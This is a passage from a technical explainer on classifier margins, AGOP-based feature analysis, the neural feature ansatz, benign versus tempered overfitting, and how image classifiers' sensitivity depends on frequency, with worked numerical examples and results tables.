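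The measured margin of 2.50 along u₁ doesn't fit the paper's formula for the data, which puts the classes at −5 and +5, so that a boundary halfway between them would be 5 away from each. The paper describes the measured margin as ε/2, which fits classes at −2.5 and +2.5, 5 apart. The logistic regression results support this reading. The noise part of w is 2.49/38.3 = 0.065 times as long as the informative part, so noise with σ = 1 should give the margins along u₁ a standard deviation of 0.065. That puts the 5th and 95th percentiles at 2.39 and 2.61, almost exactly as measured. The noise therefore had its stated size, and the signal was half as large as the formula implies. The calculations below use ±2.5.

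### Why some noise gets into the weights

The supplement to *Hold me tight!* explains the leftover sensitivity with a linear classifier that takes a single gradient step from w = 0. After that step, the weights are proportional to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. Along u₁, every example adds +2.5 to this sum because the label cancels the sign of the coordinate, so N examples add up to 2.5N. Along a noise direction, the examples add random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which mostly cancel, so their sum typically has size σ√N.

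With N = 10,000, the informative weight is 25,000 and each noise weight is typically about 100. The 99 noise weights together have length 100 × √99, or about 995. This is 4% of the informative weight, so the margin within the noise is about 2.5/0.04 = 63. In general, if each class lies a distance ε from the midpoint, then for a random noise subspace of dimension S

(margin along u₁ / margin in the noise subspace)² = σ²/(Nε²) · χ²_S,

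where χ²_S is the sum of S squared standard normal variables and averages S. The noise-to-signal ratio thus shrinks like 1/√N, and halving it takes four times as much data. This is the formula in the paper's proof. The proposition itself first gives the distribution as Nσ²χ²_S, which would mean that more data makes the classifier more sensitive to noise, and then gives a median that agrees with the proof.

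The measured margin of 38.3 is shorter than the 63 predicted by the formula, so the trained logistic regression had picked up more noise than predicted. The formula covers only one step from zero weights. Random starting weights or random batches, if training used them, would add to the noise part of w.

Longer training eventually removes the noise from a linear classifier on these data. If w points along u₁, all 10,000 examples are 2.5 from the boundary. Tilting w towards any noise direction brings some of them closer, because with so many examples, no direction in the 99 noise dimensions classifies them all correctly. (With fewer examples than noise dimensions, some direction does.) The max-margin direction is therefore u₁, and gradient descent converges to it in direction by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues.

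The noise part of the weight vector w levels off at a length of about √(99/10,000), or 0.1, because examples that already benefit from a noise pattern contribute less to later steps. The informative weight keeps growing, but only like log t, where t is the number of training steps. Raising the noise margin from 63 to 126 requires doubling the informative weight from 2.5 to 5, which roughly squares the number of steps and lowers the loss from 0.002 to 0.000004. Some sensitivity to noise therefore remains after any realistic amount of training.

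The linear calculation doesn't explain why the deep network picks up about three times as much noise as logistic regression. One possible reason is that each hidden neuron sums only the examples that activate it, so less noise cancels. If every neuron were active on half the data, this would increase the ratio by a factor of only √2. Another possible reason is that the random starting weights respond to all 100 directions, and without weight decay nothing steadily shrinks them. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

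### The average gradient outer product

These measurements were possible because the experimenters knew u₁. When nobody knows the informative directions, one option is to look for the directions that a trained model uses. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, did this with the average gradient outer product, or AGOP, and their work appeared in the journal *Science* in 2024. For a model with a single output f and n training inputs, it is the matrix

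G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For a direction z of length 1, zᵀGz is the average of (∇f(xᵢ)·z)², the squared rate at which the output changes as the input moves along z. The eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction to which the output is most sensitive on average. For a model with several outputs, G is the sum of the matrices for each output.

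A linear classifier has the same gradient, w, everywhere, so G = wwᵀ, and the only eigenvector of G with a non-zero eigenvalue is w. The margins in the table imply that the logistic regression's w is 3.7 degrees from u₁, so about 99.6% of the trace of G (the sum of its eigenvalues, or total sensitivity) lies along u₁ and 0.4% in the noise. G therefore recovers the informative direction almost exactly from the model alone. If the deep network's margins related to its gradients as they do in a linear model, about 4% of its total sensitivity would lie in the noise. This figure is rough because the network's boundary is not flat.

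The AGOP measures slopes at the training inputs, not distances to the boundary, so it can rank a direction highly even if that direction has little effect on the decision. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) gives an example, which with one constant filled in is f(x) = cos(100x₁)/10 + x₂. The average squared slope is about 50 along x₁ and 1 along x₂, so the AGOP ranks x₁ far higher. But the cosine term stays between −0.1 and 0.1, so the boundary f = 0 stays within 0.1 of the line x₂ = 0. Moving along x₁ changes the decision only for inputs in that narrow band, and a classifier that used x₂ alone would make nearly the same decisions.

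### Comparing the AGOP with a layer's weights

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also proposed that in a trained network, a layer with weight matrix W has a Gram matrix, WᵀW, proportional to the AGOP taken with respect to that layer's inputs. Since zᵀWᵀWz = ‖Wz‖² measures how strongly the layer amplifies the direction z, each layer would then amplify a direction in proportion to that direction's influence on the output. They called this proposal the Deep Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer).

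Later papers allow G to be raised to a power, WᵀW ∝ G^α, and *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses α = ½. Taking a power keeps the eigenvectors and changes the eigenvalues, so a square root turns eigenvalues of 16 and 1 into 4 and 1. We can't tell which power is right from the linear classifier in the example, because its G has only one non-zero eigenvalue, so every power of G is proportional to G.

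Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the claim on networks with five hidden layers, trained on 121 tabular classification tasks. After they subtracted the starting weights from W, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. For four tasks on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the first-layer correlation was between 0.970 and 0.998. They proved the claim only for simplified training, such as training one layer at a time from zero weights.

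High similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because it can be high before any training. In a network with five linear layers, Tansley and colleagues measured a cosine similarity between WᵀW and the matching power of G of 0.915 before training and 1.000 afterwards, where 1 means that the matrices are proportional. *Emergence in non-neural models* reports that the similarity is usually high but below 1, and that it depends on the starting weights, architecture, data and training procedure.

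Changing the input directions that the AGOP picks out tests more directly whether a network uses them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network that detected lipstick in CelebA photographs with 90.79% accuracy. The diagonal of the AGOP, which measures the network's sensitivity to each pixel, was largest around the eyes. When they replaced the lips in every test image with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.66%. Replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. The network therefore relied more on the eyes than the lips, as the AGOP had indicated, even though the lips contain the more obvious evidence of lipstick.

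### Proofs and counterexamples

The ansatz holds exactly for some linear networks. With two layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x and G = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁. If the layers start balanced, meaning W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, gradient flow preserves this equality. Substituting it gives G = (W₁ᵀW₁)², so W₁ᵀW₁ is the square root of G throughout training. Tansley and colleagues extended this earlier result to L layers, where the exponent is 1/L and so depends on depth. If the layers start unbalanced, weight decay removes the imbalance exponentially fast, and the relation holds in the limit.

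For nonlinear networks it can fail even when the network fits its target perfectly. Tansley and colleagues took the target max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), with inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. A network with two hidden neurons can represent it exactly with W equal to the identity matrix, so WᵀW amplifies all directions equally. But each slope is 1 on half the inputs, and both are 1 on a quarter of them, so

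G = ¼ [2 1; 1 2],

with the semicolon separating the rows. Its eigenvalues are ¾ and ¼, and no positive power makes them equal. The failure is mild, since the cosine similarity between WᵀW and the square root of G is still 0.97. Adding a third neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and output weight zero makes WᵀW exactly proportional to G without changing the function. Whether the ansatz holds can thus depend on weights that have no effect on the output.

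Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an alternative that must hold wherever training with weight decay converges. Let hᵢ be the layer's input on example i, gᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and λ the strength of the weight decay. At convergence the gradient with respect to W is zero, so λW = −(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives

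WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ (Wᵀgᵢ) hᵢᵀ,

where Wᵀgᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input. Like the KKT equation for homogeneous networks, this builds the weights from the training examples. It needs no adjustable exponent, and at convergence it generally matched the weights of five-layer networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 better than the AGOP did. Earlier in training it matched them poorly, so it says little about how the features form.

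The same paper contains a much stronger counterexample, with four inputs and the target τx₁x₂ + x₃x₄, where τ is small. Nearly all the data sit at the single point (1, 1, 0, 0), where the target's gradient is (τ, τ, 0, 0), and a tiny fraction is spread over other points. Because the AGOP averages over the data, it puts nearly all its weight on x₁ and x₂. But the network must also fit the rare points, and x₃x₄ has a far larger coefficient than x₁x₂, so WᵀW puts most of its weight on x₃ and x₄. Boix-Adsera and colleagues proved that the correlation between the two matrices can be made arbitrarily small. In an experiment with τ = 0.02, the AGOP's cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.068, while that of their own formula was 0.994. Such data are contrived, but an AGOP computed on common inputs could miss a direction that matters only for rare ones.

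Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, studies the weaker condition that the two matrices share a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, whatever their eigenvalues. This is equivalent to the matrices having the same product in either order. The two-neuron counterexample meets this condition, because the identity matrix shares eigenvectors with every symmetric matrix. Nyström finds that training does not always produce even this weaker agreement. In his regression experiments, the mismatch inside a layer was sometimes small only because large contributions from different sources cancelled. Similarity between the matrices is therefore weak evidence for any particular learning mechanism.

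### Finding the directions before predicting well

The AGOP can help find informative directions whether or not it matches a network's weights. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) proved in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that it can find them even when there is too little data to predict accurately. They studied kernel ridge regression, which has no hidden layers and predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. The inputs are random d-dimensional vectors of −1s and +1s, and the target is a polynomial that depends on them only through a few unknown directions.

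For a target of degree 3, accurate prediction takes on the order of d³ examples. But if the target depends on one direction and its linear part reveals that direction, on the order of d^1.5 examples are enough for the top eigenvector of the AGOP to approach it. For d = 100, d³ is a million and d^1.5 is a thousand, although the theorem gives rates of growth as d increases, not exact counts. It also requires that the informative directions not be dominated by a few input coordinates. The model's similarity measure stays fixed throughout, so the AGOP can point in the right directions even when the model has learned no new internal features.

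Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced recursive feature machines, which fit a kernel model, compute its AGOP, use it to stretch the inputs along the influential directions, and fit again. In Boix-Adsera and colleagues' tests on 120 tabular datasets, this raised average accuracy from 83.71% to 85.10%. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) analyses a linear version and proves that, for a fixed number of dimensions, the error from having only n examples shrinks like 1/√n. Noise in the one-step linear classifier shrinks at the same rate.

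In high dimensions, the total sensitivity to noise can be large even if the sensitivity to each noise direction is tiny. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) identifies a regime in which the informative subspace's share of the trace of the AGOP tends to zero, even when the AGOP is averaged over unlimited fresh inputs. The top eigenvector can still point along the informative direction. For example, if the informative direction has eigenvalue 1 and each of 10,000 noise directions has eigenvalue 0.01, the informative direction accounts for only about 1% of the trace but has by far the largest eigenvalue.

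## When a network fits noise instead of the signal

In the dataset with one informative direction, no linear classifier could have fitted the labels from noise alone, but large neural networks don't have this limit. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random classes and trained standard networks on them. A small version of the convolutional network Inception, with 1.6 million weights, fitted every random label. It classified 9.78% of new images correctly, which is about chance level with ten classes. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted its training set perfectly but classified 85.75% of new images correctly.

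Both runs used the same architecture, optimiser and images and reached the same training accuracy, so none of these can explain the difference by itself. Only the relation between images and labels had changed, so any explanation of why networks do well on new data has to include that relation. The result was similar on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, where a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and classified 0.11% of new images correctly.

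These results undermine a classical explanation, that a model does well on new data because it can represent only a limited set of functions. Rademacher complexity measures that limit by how well the set can fit random labels of −1 and +1. If networks can fit any such labels, their Rademacher complexity is about 1, the maximum, and the bound on test error becomes trivial. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also concludes that the learning algorithm generalises well without having a simple class of models.

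Fitting arbitrary labels doesn't take an especially large network. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs in d dimensions. The construction projects the inputs onto a line where no two of them coincide and gives each neuron a threshold just before one of the projected points, so that the neuron outputs zero on all earlier points. One can then choose the output weights in order, each to fit its own point without changing the outputs on earlier ones. About 100,000 weights are enough for the CIFAR-10 training set.

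Explicit regularisation doesn't explain the difference either. Inception still fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay. With true labels, turning off both weight decay and random cropping lowered its test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points, but the unregularised network was still far above chance.

When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks again fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the corrupted fraction. The networks therefore learned from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training a network first on entirely random labels sometimes helps it learn real labels later and sometimes hurts.

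### A race between signal and noise

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out when gradient descent learns a signal and when it memorises noise. Each input in their model consists of two patches of d numbers. One patch is yμ, where y is the label and μ is a fixed signal vector. The other is a noise vector ξ, drawn afresh for each example, perpendicular to μ and with standard deviation σ_p in each coordinate. Its length is close to σ_p√d when d is large, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

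SNR = ‖μ‖ / (σ_p√d).

A classifier that responds to μ fits the training set and classifies new inputs correctly. If d is larger than the number of examples n, a classifier that responds only to the n training noise vectors also fits the training set, but it does no better than chance on new inputs.

The network has m filters for each class. Each filter w is applied to both patches, through the activation function max(0, z)^q with q greater than 2, and the output weights are fixed at +1/m and −1/m. Like other first-layer weights, a filter equals its starting value, w(0), plus a combination of the training patches:

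w = w(0) ± γ μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖².

The coefficient γ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and ρᵢ measures how much it has memorised the noise of example i.

Early in training the loss pulls about equally hard on every example. All n examples push the filters along μ, but only example i pushes them along ξᵢ, and the average over the training set divides its push by n. Let a be a filter's response to the signal and b its response to one noise vector. Without constant factors, the changes per step are

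- signal: (η/m) ‖μ‖² a^(q−1)
- noise: (η/(nm)) σ_p²d b^(q−1)

where η is the step size. If the starting weights have standard deviation σ₀, then a starts near σ₀‖μ‖ and b near σ₀σ_p√d.

Both responses grow faster the larger they already are. A quantity that changes by k·a^(q−1) per step takes about 1/(k·a₀^(q−2)) steps to grow from a small a₀ to 1. Substituting the two rates and starting values gives

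- steps for the signal: m / (η σ₀^(q−2) ‖μ‖^q)
- steps for the noise: nm / (η σ₀^(q−2) (σ_p√d)^q)

and the second divided by the first is n·SNR^q. Whichever response reaches order 1 first fits the training set. The loss then stops pulling hard, and the slower response stays near its starting size.

Cao and colleagues proved this up to logarithmic factors. If n·SNR^q is large enough, the network learns the signal, and when the training loss reaches ε, the test loss is at most 6ε + exp(−n²). If n·SNR^q is small enough, the training loss still falls to ε, but the test loss stays constant.

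With q = 3 and 1,000 examples, the signal and the noise take equally long to grow when the SNR is 0.1, meaning the signal vector is a tenth as long as the noise vector. If it is a fifth as long, n·SNR³ is 8 and the signal grows eight times sooner. If it is a twentieth as long, n·SNR³ is 0.125 and the noise grows eight times sooner. With 64,000 examples, even this weaker signal would grow eight times sooner than the noise. Each halving of the SNR takes eight times as many examples to offset. These figures leave out the theorem's constants and logarithms, but they show that a signal much weaker than the noise can still grow first, because all the examples share it.

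### Fitting wrong labels without losing accuracy

Benign overfitting means that a network fits a noisy training set perfectly and still predicts about as well as possible. The name is a little misleading for Cao and colleagues' model, where all the labels are correct, so a network that learns the signal does not need to memorise anything. If some labels are wrong, a network can fit them only by memorising.

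*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds wrong labels to the model and replaces the activation function with the ordinary ReLU. The noise no longer has to be perpendicular to μ. The signal patch carries the true label, and each observed label is flipped with probability p. Test labels are flipped too, so the lowest possible test error is p, which a classifier reaches if it always recovers the true label.

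A ReLU has slope 1 whenever it is active, so a filter's growth doesn't accelerate as its response gets larger. Signal and noise therefore grow together, and the ratio of γ to the sum of the positive noise coefficients stays close to SNR² throughout training. Mislabelled examples reduce γ, and they could cancel the signal if their gradients became much larger than those of the other examples. Kou and colleagues ruled this out by proving that all examples have similar scores, and therefore similar gradients, because each score comes mostly from the example's own memorised noise. The correctly labelled majority then outweighs the mislabelled examples, provided p is small.

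A linear classifier with the same kind of weights can memorise noise and still be accurate. Suppose there are 100 training examples, 10 of them mislabelled, with d = 1,000,000, σ_p = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 30. Each noise vector has a length of about 1,000. Suppose also that training memorises each noise vector enough to add 1 to its own example's score, in favour of the observed label. The 10 mislabelled examples cancel the signal contributions of 10 correctly labelled ones, leaving a net 80, so the signal adds 80 × 30²/1,000,000 = 0.072 in favour of the true label. On a mislabelled training example, the memorised noise outweighs the signal, so the classifier reproduces the wrong label.

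A new input has its own noise vector, which is almost perpendicular to all the memorised ones. Its overlap with each memorised vector contributes about ±0.001 to the classifier's output, and the 100 contributions typically add up to about ±0.01. The signal contributes 0.072, seven times as much, so the classifier almost always predicts the true label. With ‖μ‖ = 5, the signal would contribute only 0.002, a fifth of the typical noise, and the classifier would get the true label wrong on about 42% of new inputs.

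In general, the square of this signal-to-noise comparison is proportional to n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d), which is 81 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. Kou and colleagues proved that the same quantity determines whether the ReLU network's test error can be close to p. If the quantity is above one constant, the test error is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cσ_p⁴d)), where C is another constant. If it is below a smaller constant, the test error is at least p + 0.1. In one of their simulations, with n = 20, p = 0.1, ‖μ‖ = 5 and d = 100, the quantity was 125, and the test error reached the optimum of 0.1 while the training loss went to zero.

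The threshold depends on the network as well as the data. With 100 examples, d = 10¹² and an SNR of 0.01, n·SNR³ is 0.0001, so the network with q = 3 memorises noise. For the ReLU network, n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d) is a million, well within the range where overfitting is benign. The comparison isn't exact, because Cao and colleagues bound the test loss and Kou and colleagues bound the test error, but it suggests that the choice of activation function alone can determine whether a network learns a weak signal.

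Overfitting that is benign for accuracy can still leave the boundary very close to the data. The boundary has to put each mislabelled training input in a pocket of the wrong class. Random noise almost never moves a new input into such a pocket, but a deliberately chosen change can. In the worked example with ‖μ‖ = 30, the memorised noise vectors give the weights a component of length 0.01, so the directional margin within the noise is 0.072/0.01 = 7.2, less than 1% of the length of a typical noise vector. The directional margin along the signal is 30, so the classifier is more sensitive to noise than to the signal, even though it is almost perfectly accurate.

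### What happens in fewer dimensions

Both theorems require far more dimensions than examples, so that memorising one noise vector hardly affects the score of any other input. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Kou and colleagues require d to be at least of order n², and Cao and colleagues require at least order m⁴n⁴ when q = 3. For CIFAR-10, n² is 2.5 billion, while an image has 3,072 dimensions. The conditions are probably stricter than necessary, since the simulation used n = 20 and d = 100, which is below n² = 400. But real image datasets are so far from meeting them that the theorems don't apply directly.

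Suppose the data lie on a line, the true label is the same everywhere, and the boundary falls halfway between neighbouring points with different labels. An isolated mislabelled point then makes the classifier wrong from that point halfway to its neighbour on each side. This stretch is about as long as the one around a correctly labelled point, so if 5% of the labels are wrong, the classifier is wrong on roughly 5% of the line, however many points there are. Researchers call overfitting tempered when the extra error neither disappears with more data nor grows to the level of guessing. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proved that, for two-layer ReLU networks at KKT points of the max-margin problem, overfitting is tempered in one dimension and becomes benign as the dimension grows.

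Overfitting in practical image networks seems to be tempered. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) reports that ResNets trained until they fitted noisy CIFAR-10 labels did not approach the best possible error. Stopping training before the networks fitted the wrong labels gave nearly benign results that improved as the training set grew. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves tempered overfitting for deep networks without requiring a very high or very low input dimension. However, the proof covers only networks whose neurons output 0 or 1, and it applies to the smallest network that fits the data and to randomly chosen networks that fit it, not to networks trained by gradient descent.

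Theorists have since relaxed several of the conditions for benign overfitting, but their results are usually limited in other ways. *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024) reduced the required input dimension from order n² log n to order n. Its proof covers networks trained with the hinge loss and still requires a linearly separable training set. The hinge loss is zero once an example's score is high enough. *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* (2025) allows a wider range of input distributions, but only for linear max-margin classifiers.

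*Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) proves near-benign overfitting without requiring high dimension, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. It removes that requirement by using starting weights designed to confine each correction to a small pocket around its training point. Ordinary starting weights are not designed this way, so the result shows that gradient training can overfit almost benignly in low dimension, but not that it usually does.

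*Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) changes the data model to allow several classes and noise whose distribution depends on the class, as the paper finds in real datasets. The "noise" patch then carries some information about the label, so memorising it may have some benefit. The training method can also move the threshold. According to *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025), a network learns more of a weak signal when random label noise is added during training than it does with standard gradient descent. A plausible reason is that a network can memorise a label that is permanently wrong but not one that keeps changing.

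### Whether margins predict test accuracy

Wrong labels also limit how large margins can be. If a network fits two training inputs with different labels, its boundary must pass between them, so neither margin can exceed the distance between the two inputs. *The Missing Margin* (2023) measured this limit on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that corrupting labels drastically reduced it for many inputs, including correctly labelled ones. Margins on the training set might therefore indicate how much noise a network has fitted, and so predict its accuracy on new data.

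*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) gave encouraging early evidence that margins can predict generalization. It compared three convolutional networks that all fitted CIFAR-10 almost perfectly but had test accuracies of 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%. The least accurate had trained on data with 20% of the labels corrupted. Margins in the hidden layers were larger in the most accurate network than in the least accurate one, but margins at the input layer were slightly smaller.

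"Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions" used a linear approximation to estimate margins at the input and three hidden layers, then divided each layer's margins by the spread of the data at that layer. Without this division, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant would change the hidden margins without changing any decision. The paper summarised each layer's margins with five statistics and fitted a linear formula to predict the gap between training and test accuracy from them. The predictions correlated very strongly with the true gap on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. But the formula was fitted to networks whose gaps were already known, so the result shows a correlation within a family of networks and doesn't show that larger margins cause better accuracy.

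Input margins did worse in Mouton and colleagues' later tests, unless the search stayed within the directions of greatest variation. A linear classifier helps explain why. If a new input has average score s and Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, the probability of an error is

Φ(−s / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The margin at that average input, s/‖w‖, determines this probability only if the noise has the same known size in every direction, as it does in Kou and colleagues' model. In real images it doesn't. Mouton and colleagues give the example of the border pixels of MNIST digits, which are black in every training image. A network may have a nearby boundary that can be reached by brightening them, but new digits have black borders too, so this costs no accuracy. Measuring margins only where the data vary a lot leaves out such directions.

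Larger comparisons have found few measures that work everywhere. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Some measures looked promising, and others failed surprisingly. Because averages over many networks can hide such failures, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures separately in each experimental setting. Every measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in test performance. *Position* (2025) also argues that many measures are fragile, and its tests include a margin-based measure.

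How the boundary relates to accuracy also depends on the network. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) estimated how much boundary lies near the training data at different rates of dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Convolutional networks were consistently most accurate near a local minimum of this volume, but for fully connected networks the pattern varied with the dataset and the optimiser. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affects the distance to the boundary much more than architecture or test accuracy does. A difference in margin between two networks trained by different methods is therefore weak evidence about which will be more accurate.

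## Image classifiers and the frequencies they respond to

Nobody has a list of the informative directions in photographs, so in *Hold me tight!* Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used image frequencies as the directions to test. They measured the margin, or distance from test images to the decision boundary, along each frequency. They then altered the frequencies in the training images to see whether the margins changed accordingly.

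### Splitting an image into frequencies

The frequency of an image pattern is how rapidly it alternates between light and dark. A gradual change in brightness from left to right has a low frequency, and a checkerboard of single pixels has the highest possible one. The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which the JPEG image format also uses, describes any image as a sum of such patterns. In a row of N pixels numbered from 0, pattern k has a value at pixel n proportional to

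cos(πk(2n + 1) / (2N)), where k runs from 0 to N − 1.

Pattern 0 is constant, each later pattern adds half a wave, and the last one changes sign at every pixel. Multiplying a vertical pattern by a horizontal one gives a pattern for a whole image. A 28 by 28 pixel MNIST image has 784 of these whole-image patterns, as many as it has pixels.

All the patterns are perpendicular and have length 1, so the dot product of the image with a pattern gives that pattern's coefficient, which is the amount of it in the image. With only two pixels, the patterns are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. If the pixels are 0.9 and 0.7, the low-frequency coefficient is 1.13 and the high-frequency one is 0.14. The first is much larger because the two pixels are similar, as neighbouring pixels in photographs usually are. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1.3, and so do the squares of the pixels. The DCT only rotates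 the coordinate axes, so a change to an image has the same length whether it is measured in pixels or in coefficients, and margins along frequencies are comparable with ordinary margins.

### Margins from low to high frequencies

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues arranged the coefficients in a grid with the lowest frequencies at the top left and the highest at the bottom right. They moved a square block down the diagonal and used DeepFool to measure each test image's margin within the subspace the block covered. The blocks were 8 by 8 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 16 by 16 for ImageNet. Blocks of equal size have equal dimension, so dimension can't explain differences in margin between them.

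Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had fairly even margins across frequencies. For each dataset, the trend was similar across architectures (such as LeNet and ResNet-18 on MNIST, and VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet). It was also similar for training and test images, and for blocks away from the diagonal.

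CIFAR-10 may be different because its images have low resolution. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of *Hold me tight!* suggested that the images are blurry, but that is a less likely reason, because blur removes fine detail and should make high frequencies less useful. Patterns with fewer than 32 half-waves cover the whole frequency range along each axis of an image 32 pixels wide, but only the lowest seventh of the range in a photograph 224 pixels wide. A high frequency in CIFAR-10 may therefore correspond to a low one in ImageNet. MNIST images are even smaller, but their digits are simple enough that training on the low frequencies alone did not reduce accuracy.

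### Swapping low and high frequencies

Convolutional networks might have small margins at low frequencies whatever data they are trained on. To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues reversed the grid of coefficients in both directions, so that the lowest frequency swapped places with the highest, and turned the result back into pixels. In the two-pixel example, this changes a slight difference between the pixels, (0.9, 0.7), into a large one, (0.9, −0.7). The operation loses no information and preserves the distance between any two images. The team then trained new networks on the altered images.

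The margins largely swapped too. On MNIST and ImageNet, the new networks had small margins at high frequencies and large ones at low frequencies, although the curves were not exact mirror images of the originals. On CIFAR-10, the margins were even across frequencies, so little change was visible. The table gives the accuracy of each network on new images of the kind it was trained on.

| Dataset | Network | Trained on normal images | Trained on swapped images |
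|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 99.35% | 99.34% |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 99.53% | 99.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 89.39% | 87.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 91.19% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 68.12% |

Networks trained on normal CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images performed at or near chance on images with swapped frequencies, and vice versa. The same architecture therefore produced very different classifiers, and the training data determined which frequencies they were sensitive to. If the architecture alone had set the margins, they would have stayed small at low frequencies.

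The accuracy losses show that the architecture also matters, because a fully connected network would have had none apart from chance variation. Its first layer computes Wx. If R is the matrix that performs the swap, a network with starting weights WRᵀ gives the same outputs on the swapped images Rx as the original network gives on x. The gradients rotate likewise, so the two networks still match after every step of gradient descent. Independent Gaussian starting weights are as likely to be WRᵀ as W, so on average neither dataset has an advantage. The argument fails for sign descent, and so for Adam, because they depend on the choice of axes. It also doesn't apply to convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring pixels. The swap makes those pixels less alike.

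The drop of eight percentage points on ImageNet probably overstates how much swapping reduces accuracy. The comparison network came ready-made from the PyTorch library, while the network for swapped images had untuned settings and stopped at epoch 68 of a planned 90. On CIFAR-10, where both versions had the same training settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.0 points.

### Removing high frequencies

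Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also trained networks on low-pass CIFAR-10 images, which kept only the lowest-frequency 16 by 16 block of each image's coefficients, a quarter of the total. A DenseNet-121 trained on these images had very large margins at high frequencies, much larger than those of one trained on normal images. Training the normal network on low-pass images for a few more epochs also gave it very large margins at high frequencies.

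| Network | Normal training, normal images | Normal training, low-pass images | Low-pass training, low-pass images | Low-pass training, normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 61.40% | 84.81% | 85.16% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 46.99% | 84.77% | 85.47% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 27.45% | 88.51% | 89.67% |

The low-pass images contain enough information for a DenseNet-121 trained on them to classify 88.51% correctly, but the same network trained on normal images classifies only 27.45% of them correctly. The normally trained network fails because its decisions depend on the missing frequencies. The network trained on low-pass images is approximately invariant to those frequencies, so restoring them doesn't reduce its accuracy.

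These accuracies also give some evidence about margins that doesn't depend on DeepFool. Filtering an image moves it within the subspace of the removed frequencies. If the decision changes, the distance to the boundary within that subspace is at most the length of the removed part. DenseNet-121's accuracy fell by 65.6 points, so its decision changed on at least 65.6% of test images. The failures differ widely between architectures, even though the data were the same. DenseNet-121 was the most accurate network on normal images and the least accurate on filtered ones.

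In a fully connected first layer, invariance to high frequencies can arise because each gradient step is a combination of training inputs. Gradient steps on low-pass images therefore never change the weights along high frequencies, and weight decay gradually shrinks the high-frequency components left from initialization. This argument is only approximate for convolutional filters, which can't treat each frequency separately because they are small and shared across positions. Repeating the experiment without weight decay would show how much of the invariance is due to weight decay.

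### Forgetting and relearning

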